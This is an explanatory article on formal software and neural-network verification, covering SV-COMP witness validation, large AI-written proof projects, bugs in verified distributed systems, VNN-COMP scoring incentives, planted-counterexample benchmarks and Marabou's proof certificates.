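A correctness witness in the competition can contain less than this. As Strejček explains, it is valid if all the conditions in it are invariants and the program has the required property. The invariants don't have to help prove the property. "s is even" would therefore be a valid witness for the loop, as would a trivially true condition such as 0 = 0. A validator given either one would have to find s = 2i itself, which is the difficult part of verifying the program.

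Strejček's own example of a correctness witness is incomplete in this sense. It is for a repaired version of the summing program that stores s in a type larger than one byte. According to the witness, at the start of each pass, s is at most 255i and neither i nor n exceeds 255. The sum therefore can't exceed 65,025, which is too small to wrap round. But the witness doesn't imply that s is at least as large as the last number read, since it allows a state in which the program has read a single 5 and s is 0. The validator has to add this missing condition itself. Here the condition is easy to prove once wrapping has been ruled out, but the definition of validity doesn't guarantee that the omitted part will always be easy to prove.

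For this reason, many validators are also verifiers. UAutomizer, CPAchecker, Goblint and Mopsa all compete in both roles. When a validator confirms a witness, it may have relied on the supplied invariants or found its own proof. If the verifier and the validator share code, the same bug may affect both.

The newest version of the format lets a verifier mark its invariants as inductive, so a validator could confirm them with the first two checks alone. SV-COMP 2026 didn't support this feature yet, because it had appeared shortly before the competition and too few tools could handle it (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*).

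### Checking costs almost as much as verifying

At SV-COMP 2026, a verifier had 15 minutes of processor time for each task, while a validator had 1.5 minutes to check a violation witness and 5 minutes to check a correctness witness. In earlier years, validators had 15 minutes for a correctness witness, the same as verifiers had for the original task. The organisers shortened this limit to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the task is to solve.

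Verification used 9 years of processor time and validation used 8. An average validation run took about ten seconds, compared with almost four and a half minutes for a verification run, but there were 24 million validation runs and about 1.07 million verification runs. The competition sends each witness to every suitable validator, whereas a user might be satisfied with one validator.

Every property in the C and Java contests had a format for violation witnesses, but several had none for correctness witnesses:

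| Property | Correctness witnesses in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The program never calls its error function | Yes, but none for the categories on arrays, floating-point numbers and dynamically allocated memory, and only on trial for concurrent programs |
| Signed whole numbers never overflow | Yes, but only on trial for concurrent programs |
| The program always terminates | Only on trial |
| Memory safety | None |
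| The program releases all its memory before it ends | None |
| No data races | None |
| Java assertions always hold | Only on trial |
| No uncaught errors in Java ("runtime exceptions") | None |

"On trial" means that validators examined the witnesses but their results didn't affect the scores. Where no witness format exists, a verifier that declares a program correct provides only its verdict. This is true of memory safety, even though memory errors are among the easiest flaws to confirm, since a sanitizer can detect them when given the right file. One difficulty is that the existing format expresses invariants as C conditions, and it's hard to write one about a chain of memory blocks of unknown length.

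UAutomizer, the overall winner for C programs, solved 16,550 of 36,402 tasks, or about 45%. In another 736 cases its verdict was right, but no validator confirmed the required witness. It also gave ten wrong verdicts, of which seven were false alarms and three were "wrong proofs", in which it reported a faulty program as correct. The organisers could recognise these three because they had an expected verdict for each program, which someone running UAutomizer on a new program would not have.

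Of the 736 unconfirmed verdicts, 569 were reports of a violation and 167 were claims of correctness. Many claims of correctness needed no witness at all, so these counts don't show that correctness is easier to confirm. Other verifiers had a much larger share of unconfirmed results. In the category about reaching error functions, ESBMC-kind solved 7,273 tasks and gave 2,456 more correct verdicts that no validator confirmed, about a quarter of its correct verdicts.

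The validators made mistakes too. The table shows the leading validators' results on witnesses in the newer formats. Of these, 105,754 correctness witnesses and 32,303 violation witnesses had an expected result.

| Witnesses | Validator | Settled correctly | Wrongly confirmed | Wrongly refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | UAutomizer | 74,061 | 11 | 0 |
| Correctness | CPAchecker | 73,398 | 2 | 16 |
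| Correctness | Goblint | 52,863 | 0 | 0 |
| Violation | CPAchecker | 23,916 | 8 | 131 |
| Violation | Witch | 19,229 | 0 | 24 |

A fourth validator, MetaVal, wrongly confirmed 17 correctness witnesses in the error-function category alone. These error counts are uncertain because many of the expected results come from a vote among the validators.

CPAchecker settled about 74% of violation witnesses, more than any other validator. In the error-function category, it settled 12,312 of 19,560, or 63%, which is surprisingly low because reports of flaws are supposed to be easy to check. According to SV-COMP (2026), however, 13,741 of these 19,560 witnesses were wrong. To refute a wrong witness, a validator has to rule out every run that fits the witness's description, and it has only 90 seconds to do so.

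Many of the competition's tasks were based on the code of Intel's TDX module, which helps isolate virtual machines from the rest of a computer. In 1,291 cases, a verifier had produced a correctness witness for a version with a known violation. To refute such a witness, a validator has to find either a false invariant or the flaw that the verifier missed. CPAchecker refuted six of these witnesses, and no other validator refuted any. No validator wrongly confirmed any of them, so most of the false claims remained undecided.

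### A kernel that took 20 person-years

A full machine-checked proof contains enough detail for a proof assistant to confirm each step without having to find missing invariants. The best-known example for a large program is the proof of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what all other programs may do). It shows that the C code does what a formal specification requires, which is much more than the absence of crashes.

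*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4 took 20 person-years. The proof had 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Few organisations could justify that effort, and most software is far longer than seL4.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that language models would make this kind of proof much cheaper. Kleppmann thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker, but the Lean kernel fault of July 2026 showed this was somewhat optimistic.

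### Proofs for 123 libraries

A large test of this prediction came less than a year later. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Smith (2026) explains in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for testing open-source software.

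OSS-Fuzz relies on fuzz tests, small programs that pass a string of bytes to a library. A fuzzer runs each test repeatedly with different strings, looking for a crash. According to RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls into a library. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody had to read the 180 million lines.

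Each proof covers every input up to a set size, not just the inputs a fuzzer has tried. Reusing the tests also solves part of the specification problem, because the library's developers had already decided what to test, and the requirement not to crash needs little explanation.

The proofs are about compiled code, the instructions the processor carries out, so a proof should fail if the compiler introduces an error while translating the source code.

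However, each proof has precise limits:

| What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Calls made by the test programs | Other ways in which an application might use the library |
| Inputs up to a set size | Larger inputs |
| Crashes caused by memory errors | Wrong results that don't cause a crash |
| Programs with a single thread | Data races and other problems between threads |
| Code compiled for RISC-V processors, with all libraries built into the program file | Versions compiled for other processors, including those in most laptops and phones |
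| A formal model of Linux | Differences between the model and the real system |

An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file could satisfy such a specification. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic warns against calling verified software bug-free, because the guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof.

The number of proof lines is also a poor measure of what the project achieved. The libraries average about 1.5 million lines of proof each, more than seven times as many as seL4, but for a much weaker property. Proofs about individual processor instructions tend to be long, and nobody had to keep these short enough for people to maintain.

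The work uncovered flaws that years of testing had missed. One was a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and make the program write outside its memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. A third depended on the order in which a program performed operations on files. Each flaw was found because the work tried to cover all inputs, including one the tests had not reached.

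### Bugs in systems with a proof

A proof's specification may leave out something a user needs. Research on distributed systems gives some idea of how often this matters. These systems keep copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies must stay consistent even when messages get lost or servers crash. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to program.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, tested the systems with faulty networks and file systems, and looked for bugs that they knew from other systems. They found 16 bugs:

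| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and clients | 11 | A server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could approve an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A promise to carry out each request exactly once was missing |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Verdi's server crashed because its connecting code relied on a single operating system call always returning a whole request. The network doesn't guarantee this, so the server sometimes tried to interpret part of a request. Another bug let a client hide a second command inside the name of a data entry, after which the server answered ordinary requests with the wrong values.

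Chapar's verified algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. In one test, a client stored "NA" under a name and then replaced it with "Request". A second client read "Request" and stored "Reply" under another name. The network then delivered the "NA" message a second time, and a server applied it again. A third client could now read "Reply" but found "NA" where "Request" should have been. The algorithm was verified to prevent this, but only on a reliable network.

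The bug in IronFleet's specification also involved duplicate messages. IronFleet could carry out the same request twice without violating anything its developers had proved. Three other bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make IronFleet's tools approve incorrect programs. One occurred with incompatible versions of software libraries, and the other when the operating system sent a signal to the tools while they were running.

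Despite the 16 bugs, verification seems to have removed the kind of error it was meant to remove. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and specifically searched for protocol bugs, but found none. Many of the known bugs they analysed in mature distributed systems without proofs were in the protocols.

The remaining bugs were also concentrated in a small part of the trusted base. The specifications, connecting code and auxiliary tools typically had only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of a trusted base that also included the operating system and the compiler. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built testing tools for these parts, which detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They caution that they studied only three systems. They also concentrated on the systems' source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere in the trusted base.

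The verified version of zlib from April 2026 fits the same pattern, since both bugs that kirancodes.me describes were outside the verified code.

### Who writes the specification?

In mathematics, the specification is usually the easy part. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on 20 November has about 17 million lines of Lean. No one can read all of that, but the hypothesis itself is short, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Most programs have no agreed statement of what they should do. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to write down how an application should behave before an AI system can prove anything about it, and designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong when people use it.

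An Anthropic experiment suggests how much depends on this step. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs, which make a program break one of its own rules, often without crashing. Most came from the database SQLite and the image library image-png. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the old source code and counted a bug as found if the model supplied an input that produced different results before and after the repair.

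In one method, the model tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct. It found 8 of the 21 bugs when it had to work out the program's rules from the code, and all 21 when it was told which rule to check. When the model instead reviewed the code as an agent, telling it the rule raised the number of bugs it found from 11 to 20.

These were informal arguments, so the experiment doesn't measure how well formal proofs work. The hints also gave the model more than a specification, because each one pointed to a rule that the researchers knew the program broke. Some newer models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing any code, so memorization may also have raised the results. But it probably doesn't explain the jump from 8 to 21, because the researchers tested the same model with and without the hints. In the 13 additional cases, the model could find the bug in the code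 once it was told what the code was supposed to do.

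## How are tools scored when nobody knows the right answer?

SV-COMP's organisers have an expected verdict for every program. In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, tools try to determine whether properties such as local robustness hold, and the organisers rarely know the answers in advance, especially for the harder questions. Both competitions need rules that discourage guessing, but VNN-COMP also needs a way to decide which tool is wrong when tools disagree.

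### How sure should a tool be before it answers?

A verifier that can't decide may say so and get 0 points. Otherwise the scores are as follows:

| Competition | Right "holds" | Right "violated" | Wrong "holds" | Wrong "violated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-COMP | +2 | +1 | −32 | −16 |
| VNN-COMP | +10 | +10 | −150 | −150 |

Suppose a tool is right with probability p. If it declares a program correct at SV-COMP, its expected score is 2p − 32(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 16/17, or about 94.1%. If it reports a violation, its expected score is p − 16(1 − p). The reward and penalty are both half as large, so the threshold is the same. At VNN-COMP, the expected score is 10p − 150(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 15/16, or 93.75%.

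The real thresholds are a little different. As Beyer and Strejček explain, in categories that require a witness, SV-COMP awards points only if a validator confirms it, but it always deducts points for a wrong verdict. If validators confirm only three quarters of a tool's right answers, as happened with ESBMC-kind in the error-function category, the threshold rises to about 95.5%.

VNN-COMP groups its questions into benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100, the others get a proportional share, and a negative total counts as 0. A mistake therefore lowers a tool's score much more on a small benchmark. In 2025 the verifier CORA was penalized once on safeNLP, a benchmark with 1,080 questions about classifying sentences, and its score fell from 90.9 to 89.5. On a benchmark with 12 questions about control systems, CORA answered 11 correctly and one incorrectly, for a total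 of −40 points and a score of 0. PyRAT answered only eight of the 12, all correctly, and scored 66.7. Once a tool's total on a benchmark is negative, further mistakes there don't lower its score.

### "Holds" wins by default

When tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the tool that claims a violation, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). That tool's claim counts as correct if and only if it supplies a valid counterexample. To check the counterexample, the organisers run the network on the input themselves and ignore any outputs listed in the tool's file.

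This is a reasonable demand, because a tool can run its own counterexample before submitting it. In 2026, a new tool called Agate failed to meet it because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexample files. On safeNLP alone, it lost 150 points 661 times. Most of Agate's verdicts were probably right, since the two leading tools found valid counterexamples for 662 of the questions. But Agate had no evidence for them.

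A "holds" answer needs no evidence. It earns 10 points unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample. Let q be the probability that the answer is wrong, and d the probability that another tool exposes a wrong answer. The tool then loses 150 points with probability qd and gains 10 otherwise, so its expected score is

10(1 − qd) − 150qd = 10 − 160qd.

Answering "holds" pays as long as q is below 1/(16d).

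| Chance that another tool exposes a wrong "holds" (d) | "Holds" pays if the chance of being wrong (q) is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 62.5% |
| less than 6.25% | no limit |

The threshold of 93.75% therefore applies only if other tools expose every mistake. If they expose one in ten, a tool can be wrong more often than right and still gain points overall. If they expose fewer than one in sixteen, a tool can gain points by answering "holds" every time without analyzing the network.

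The tool SobolBox tries many inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs near the most promising ones, and answers "holds" if the range it has found contains no violation. Its own description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025, SobolBox gave 816 of them on safeNLP. Kaulen and colleagues published two rankings, one with stricter rules for judging counterexamples than the other. Of the 816 answers, 21 were penalized in the strict ranking, which decided the official places, and 403 in the lenient one.

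If all 403 answers were wrong, q was about 49%, and d was about 5% in the strict ranking. The formula then gives 5.9 points per answer, or a total of 4,800 points, which is what SobolBox earned from its "holds" answers. SobolBox's total for the whole benchmark was −54,170 points in the lenient ranking.

The verifier NNV benefited even more on a benchmark of 200 image-classification questions. It returned "holds" for 190 of them and came first in the strict ranking. The lenient ranking penalised 19 of these answers, which reduced NNV's score to 0. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

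### Counterexamples on the edge

The two rankings existed because different hardware may round numbers differently. Suppose a tool finds an altered image for which the wrong label scores 0.0000003 higher than the right one. On the organisers' computer, the wrong label might score 0.0000002 lower for the same image. The strict ranking didn't accept such an image as proof of a violation, but the lenient one did, because it allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

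Tools that found these borderline counterexamples earned their points even under the strict ranking. The winner, α,β-CROWN, got credit for 647 violations on safeNLP in both rankings. Two tools could therefore give opposite answers to the same question and both earn 10 points under the strict ranking.

The scores and the burden of proof stayed the same in 2026, but the organisers made the treatment of borderline cases explicit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the permitted range, and that the organisers run the network on it with fixed software versions. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns 10 points and shows that any "holds" answer to the same question is wrong. If the output violates the property only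 within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns 10 points, but tools that answered "holds" also keep their points.

The organisers call this a compromise. It keeps a tool that correctly proved a property from losing points over another tool's rounding error, but it also protects a tool that wrongly answered "holds" when the only counterexamples anyone found were borderline.

SobolBox answered more cautiously in 2026. It gave no "holds" answers on safeNLP and received no penalties there, but it scored only 18.8, compared with 64.4 in the strict ranking the year before.

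α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University had created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Vibecheck drew no penalties in the regular track, although it answered "holds" 1,947 times. This is a good record against 12 other tools, but it shows only that none of them supplied a counterexample that counted.

### Hiding counterexamples on purpose

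In 2023 the competition included a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of network for images. No participant found a counterexample to any of its properties, and the verifier Marabou reported that all of them held. These claims later turned out to be unsound, but the other tools' results couldn't have revealed this.

For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built networks with counterexamples they knew in advance. The difficulty was hiding these counterexamples from the attack that verifiers usually run first. An attack is a quick search that starts from a random permitted input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most favours a wrong label. If the attack succeeds, the tool reports a violation and never runs the step that might wrongly prove the property.

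For each of 26 small networks, the researchers chose 20 random points with random labels. For ten of these points, they also chose a counterexample near the edge of the permitted range. They then trained the network towards two conflicting goals: giving the wrong label at the ten counterexamples and the right label at any input an attack tried. The wrong label had to win by only a small margin, because a large one would have made the counterexamples easier to find. When the researchers trained a network only against the latest attack, each correction tended to undo earlier ones and no counterexample stayed hidden. Training against up to 300 recent attacks per point solved this.

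Finally, they searched again with much stronger attacks and kept only the planted counterexamples that these attacks missed, which were 206 of the 260. For two networks, where the permitted changes were 0.2 and 0.5, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from the nearest input with the right label. The other 260 points stayed in the benchmark so developers couldn't assume every property was false.

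The verifiers' own searches also missed most of the counterexamples. On the 12 networks with one to three ordinary convolutional layers, no tested version of any verifier found more than 4% of the counterexamples on average. This suggests that d can be very small for well-hidden flaws.

The benchmark exposed errors in three verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both "proved" false properties of networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window over an image and averages the values inside it. Both tools used the auto_LiRPA library, which assumed that the window always moved by its own width and computed wrong bounds without warning when it didn't. The library's developers have since fixed this. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false results for 19 of the 20 hidden counterexamples in the transformers and all ten in another network. Its developers suspected the connection to an external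 solver, but the cause remains unknown.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, but neither could handle the transformers. A clean result is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by making their bounds too narrow. Depending on the tool and the network, the benchmark detected this only once the bounds had shrunk by 26 to 50%. Smaller errors got through. (Auditors of language models also plant flaws to test their methods, as a later section explains.)

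VNN-COMP 2025 used a version of the benchmark with 50 questions, each with a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 but answered "holds" 12 times, and CORA answered "holds" 18 times. All 30 "holds" answers contradicted the benchmark's description. The strict ranking still gave them 10 points each, because the scoring relied on the counterexamples that tools had submitted, and only the lenient ranking penalised them. The organisers wrote that they would explore using known answers in such cases, and their 2026 report still lists this as a plan.

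The 2026 version had 60 questions. Some seem to have been about true properties, since five tools each verified 14. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples but received one penalty, so it finished behind Vibecheck, which found 39. NeuralSAT received eight penalties and finished with a negative score.

Another benchmark has known answers because it is built from SAT problems. Its author generates 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas and translates each into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable. SobolBox received 33 penalties on this benchmark in 2025. For 2026, its developer added a special search for these networks. The search never answers "holds", and it found 49 of the 50 counterexamples with no penalties.

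### Two validators can decide

At SV-COMP, the expected verdict for a program doesn't show whether a witness is valid, because a verifier may give the right verdict but support it with a condition that isn't an invariant. The organisers know the right answer only for handcrafted witnesses and for witnesses that accompany a wrong verdict, which must be invalid.

For all other witnesses, the validators vote. If at least two of them confirm or refute a witness and at least 75% of these agree, the majority's answer becomes the expected result. Otherwise the witness doesn't count. If only two or three validators give a verdict, they must therefore all agree, since two out of three is only 67%. If four do, three matching verdicts are enough.

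Validators gain and lose the same points as verifiers. A validator loses 32 points for wrongly confirming a correctness witness and 16 for wrongly refuting one. A validator overruled by the vote loses these points even if it was right, unless its developers convince the community that the vote was wrong. In that case, the organisers remove the witness from the competition.

A validator that confirms every witness could score well in a category where most witnesses are valid. With 980 valid correctness witnesses and 20 invalid ones, for example, it would earn 1,960 points and lose 640, for a total of 1,320. SV-COMP prevents this by averaging the scores for valid and invalid witnesses separately and weighting the two averages equally. The validator then averages 2 points on the valid witnesses and −32 on the invalid ones. The sum of these averages, −30, is multiplied by half the number of witnesses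 to give a score of −15,000.

This protects against indiscriminate confirmation, but it can't correct a mistaken vote. If two validators each wrongly confirm 1% of invalid witnesses, and their errors are independent, they will both confirm one invalid witness in 10,000. If the same bug causes their errors, they will both confirm one in 100. The auto_LiRPA bug shows how this could happen. For one of the pooling networks, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported that all nine false properties held. Under SV-COMP's voting rule, these two answers would have been enough to make "holds" the expected result, provided no other tool contradicted them. A third tool that found a counterexample would have prevented this, but Zhou and colleagues had chosen these counterexamples because they were hard to find.

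### Sixty-eight answers from one tool

One benchmark at VNN-COMP 2025 had 80 questions about whether a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable. α,β-CROWN was the only tool to solve any of them. It found 12 counterexamples, which anyone can check, and answered "holds" for the other 68.

We can't infer from the 150-point penalty that these 68 answers were right, because no other tool could have exposed a mistake. The penalty still gave the developers a reason to be careful, since they couldn't be sure that they would have no competition. A vote was impossible with only one tool. In 2026 Vibecheck solved the benchmark too, and both tools reported 68 properties that hold and 12 that don't. This makes the answers more credible, although Vibecheck has borrowed some of α,β-CROWN's techniques and could make the same mistakes.

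Planted counterexamples provide evidence about the tool. In 2025, α,β-CROWN gave no false "holds" answers on SoundnessBench. But those questions were about a different kind of network from the drone controller, and a bug might affect only the controller.

If each of the 68 answers came with a certificate, a checker could check each one individually, even if no other tool had tried the benchmark. A sound checker would reject every "holds" answer that lacked a valid proof. An accepted proof would still show that the drone is stable only if the formal property correctly describes stability and the proof accounts for the rounding that caused so much trouble with counterexamples.

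The SAT Competition can disqualify a solver for an incorrect proof because its participants already know how to write proofs. VNN-COMP doesn't require proofs yet. Kaulen and colleagues called such a requirement a longer-term goal in 2025, as did Ladner and colleagues in 2026.

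## Can a neural network come with a proof that no input makes it fail?

Few neural network verifiers can write a proof for a "holds" answer. The best-studied exception is a version of Marabou from 2022.

A verification query is the question of whether any input in a given region makes a network produce an output in a forbidden region. For local robustness, the input region contains every image that differs from a given one by at most a set amount, and the forbidden region contains every output in which a wrong label scores highest. Anyone can check a failing input by running the network on it, except in the borderline cases that caused problems at VNN-COMP. But the claim that no input fails covers infinitely many inputs, if we treat them as real numbers.

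Most existing proofs are about networks built from ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values it receives and applies ReLU to the result. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative (at 0 it can count as either). If we knew which ReLUs were active, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, and the multipliers from Farkas' lemma could certify that no input fails. But different inputs activate different ReLUs.

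### A proof for two ReLUs

A simple example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two outputs, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). The forbidden region is where both outputs are at least 0.4. No input reaches it, because x and −x can't both be positive. But a checker needs this argument in a form it can test mechanically.

Verifiers usually try a linear relaxation first. It replaces each ReLU with inequalities that hold for the true values but may also allow other values. For inputs between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU is a bent line from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the tightest relaxation is the triangle with these three corners. For our network, this gives a ≥ 0, a ≥ x and a ≤ (1 + x)/2, and likewise b ≥ 0, b ≥ −x and b ≤ (1 − x)/2.

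These inequalities still allow x = 0 with a = b = 0.5, which lies in the forbidden region. The real network's outputs are both 0 when x is 0, so this is not a counterexample, but the relaxation hasn't proved that the network avoids the region. It would have proved this if the forbidden region had been "both outputs are at least 0.6", because adding the two upper limits gives a + b ≤ 1.

The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases, x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0. In each case one ReLU is inactive and outputs 0, which contradicts the requirement that its output be at least 0.4.

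| Case | From the case | From the forbidden region | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | a ≤ 0 | −a ≤ −0.4 | 0 ≤ −0.4 |
| x ≥ 0 | b ≤ 0 | −b ≤ −0.4 | 0 ≤ −0.4 |

The proof is a small tree whose root is the query and whose two branches are the cases. Each leaf holds a Farkas vector, the list of multipliers that produces the contradiction. Here the multipliers are 1 for the two inequalities in the table and 0 for all others.

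### How Marabou records a proof

Marabou already searched in this way before it could produce proofs. It solves the linear part of a query, splits on a ReLU if the result is inconclusive, and continues until every branch ends in a contradiction or it finds a counterexample. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended Marabou to record the tree of splits.

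They illustrate the method with a network that has two ReLUs in a row. The first computes p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. The second computes the output, y = ReLU(−2p), and the forbidden region is y between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof tree has three leaves:

- If the first ReLU is inactive, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0. But it is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If the first is active and the second inactive, y is 0. But it must be at least 0.25.
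- If both are active, the second ReLU's input is −2x₁ + 2x₂ and must be at least 0. But it is at most −4 + 2 = −2.

In the last case, the linear part of the query has five equations, and the Farkas vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) gives a multiplier for each. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding the results eliminates p and leaves an expression that must equal 0 but can't exceed −2. When two limits on the same variable directly contradict each other, as in the second leaf, Marabou records only the variable's name.

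A verifier may tighten the limits on its variables thousands of times during a search, and storing a separate justification for each step would take too much memory. Marabou instead keeps two vectors for each variable, which show how its current lower and upper limits follow from the limits at the start of the branch. If a variable's lower limit exceeds its upper limit, the difference between its two vectors is the Farkas vector for the leaf.

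Some limits don't follow from linear equations. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. Marabou stores such a step as a lemma, with the name of the rule and a vector that proves the starting limit.

The checker first compares the root of the tree with the query and then visits every branch. At each split, it confirms that the two cases are the active and inactive states of a ReLU in the network. It also confirms that each lemma follows one of the permitted rules. At each leaf, it combines the equations using the vector and calculates the result's largest possible value within the current limits. The leaf passes if this value is negative. The checker does not need to search or choose where to split.

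Each split can double the number of branches, so a network with n ReLUs may need as many as 2^n leaves, or about 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. Good verifiers avoid most splits by determining early that many ReLUs stay active or inactive throughout the region. But the general problem is NP-complete, so if every true "holds" answer had a polynomial-length proof, NP would equal coNP.

Isac and colleagues tested proof production on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with four properties for each. Marabou's result for 113 of the 180 queries was that no counterexample existed, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than verification. However, the researchers had switched off the verification methods that couldn't yet produce proofs of their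 steps, so the 5.7% probably doesn't include the extra time needed to work without those methods. The proofs also didn't cover the simplifications that Marabou made before it began recording its steps.

The checker rejected 77 leaves in 16 of the 113 proofs, probably because rounding errors had corrupted the vectors. The researchers passed these leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed each one in under 20 seconds, which showed that Marabou's verdicts were right even though some of its certificates were defective.

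### A more reliable checker

Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. Rounding can therefore turn a slightly positive value at a leaf into a slightly negative one, in which case the checker accepts a false proof.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe a second checker, Imarabou, which calculates with exact numbers, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*. They wrote it in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover, and used Imandra to prove that when a leaf passes the check, its linear constraints have no solution. They also proved that the two cases of a split cover every possibility and that the rules for lemmas are valid. They left it to future work to combine these results into a proof that the whole program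 is sound.

Exact arithmetic made the checks much slower. Desmartin and colleagues tried both checkers on 90 proofs from a robot navigation benchmark whose networks have only 32 ReLUs. Both accepted all 90, but Marabou's checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof and Imarabou took about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. The researchers believe much of the difference comes from data structures they chose to make the program easy to verify, so a faster version may be possible.

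Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes writing the certificates as exact fractions. A solver could use floating-point arithmetic internally, but it would have to export multipliers that cancel every variable exactly. Gokavarapu proves that a contradiction among inequalities in d variables never needs more than d + 1 of them, so most multipliers in a long vector can be 0. A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), describes a verifier that would assemble such certificates into a tree. The first paper gives worked examples and the second outlines experiments, so they don't show how large the fractions would become or how long a solver would take to find them.

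### Smaller proofs

Marabou records lemmas as soon as it derives them, and many turn out to be useless. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-step method for removing them. The first step works backwards from each contradiction, as DRAT-trim does, and deletes the lemmas that no contradiction depends on.

The second step takes advantage of contradictions that are stronger than necessary. Suppose the largest possible value at a leaf is −2, and without a certain lemma it would be −1. Since −1 is still negative, the leaf doesn't need the lemma. The algorithm sorts the lemmas by how much they contribute and drops them, starting with the smallest contributors, as long as the value stays below 0.

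The table gives averages over the queries that have no counterexample and that every tested version of Marabou solved. Proof size is the number of vectors, counting both leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | ReLUs per network | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
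| Control systems (Cersyve) | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 7.8 s |
| Handwritten digits (CORA) | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |

The digit network has almost six times as many ReLUs as an ACAS Xu network, but its original proofs were only a sixth as long. Proof length depends on how many splits and lemmas a query requires, and a small region around one image may require few. But each vector took about 150 times as long to check because it combines more and longer equations. Before minimization, checking a proof for the digit network took 1,633 seconds, longer than the 1,278 seconds needed to find it. After minimization, checking took 266 seconds and verification took 1,583.

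Minimization also made more proofs possible. Limited to 16 gigabytes, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and proved that 82 had no counterexample. The first step alone prevented all the memory failures and raised the number of proofs to 107, although 29 queries then exceeded the five-hour limit.

*PICID* (2025) uses the proofs during the search itself, to learn clauses from contradictions as a SAT solver does.

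### Proving a simpler network safe

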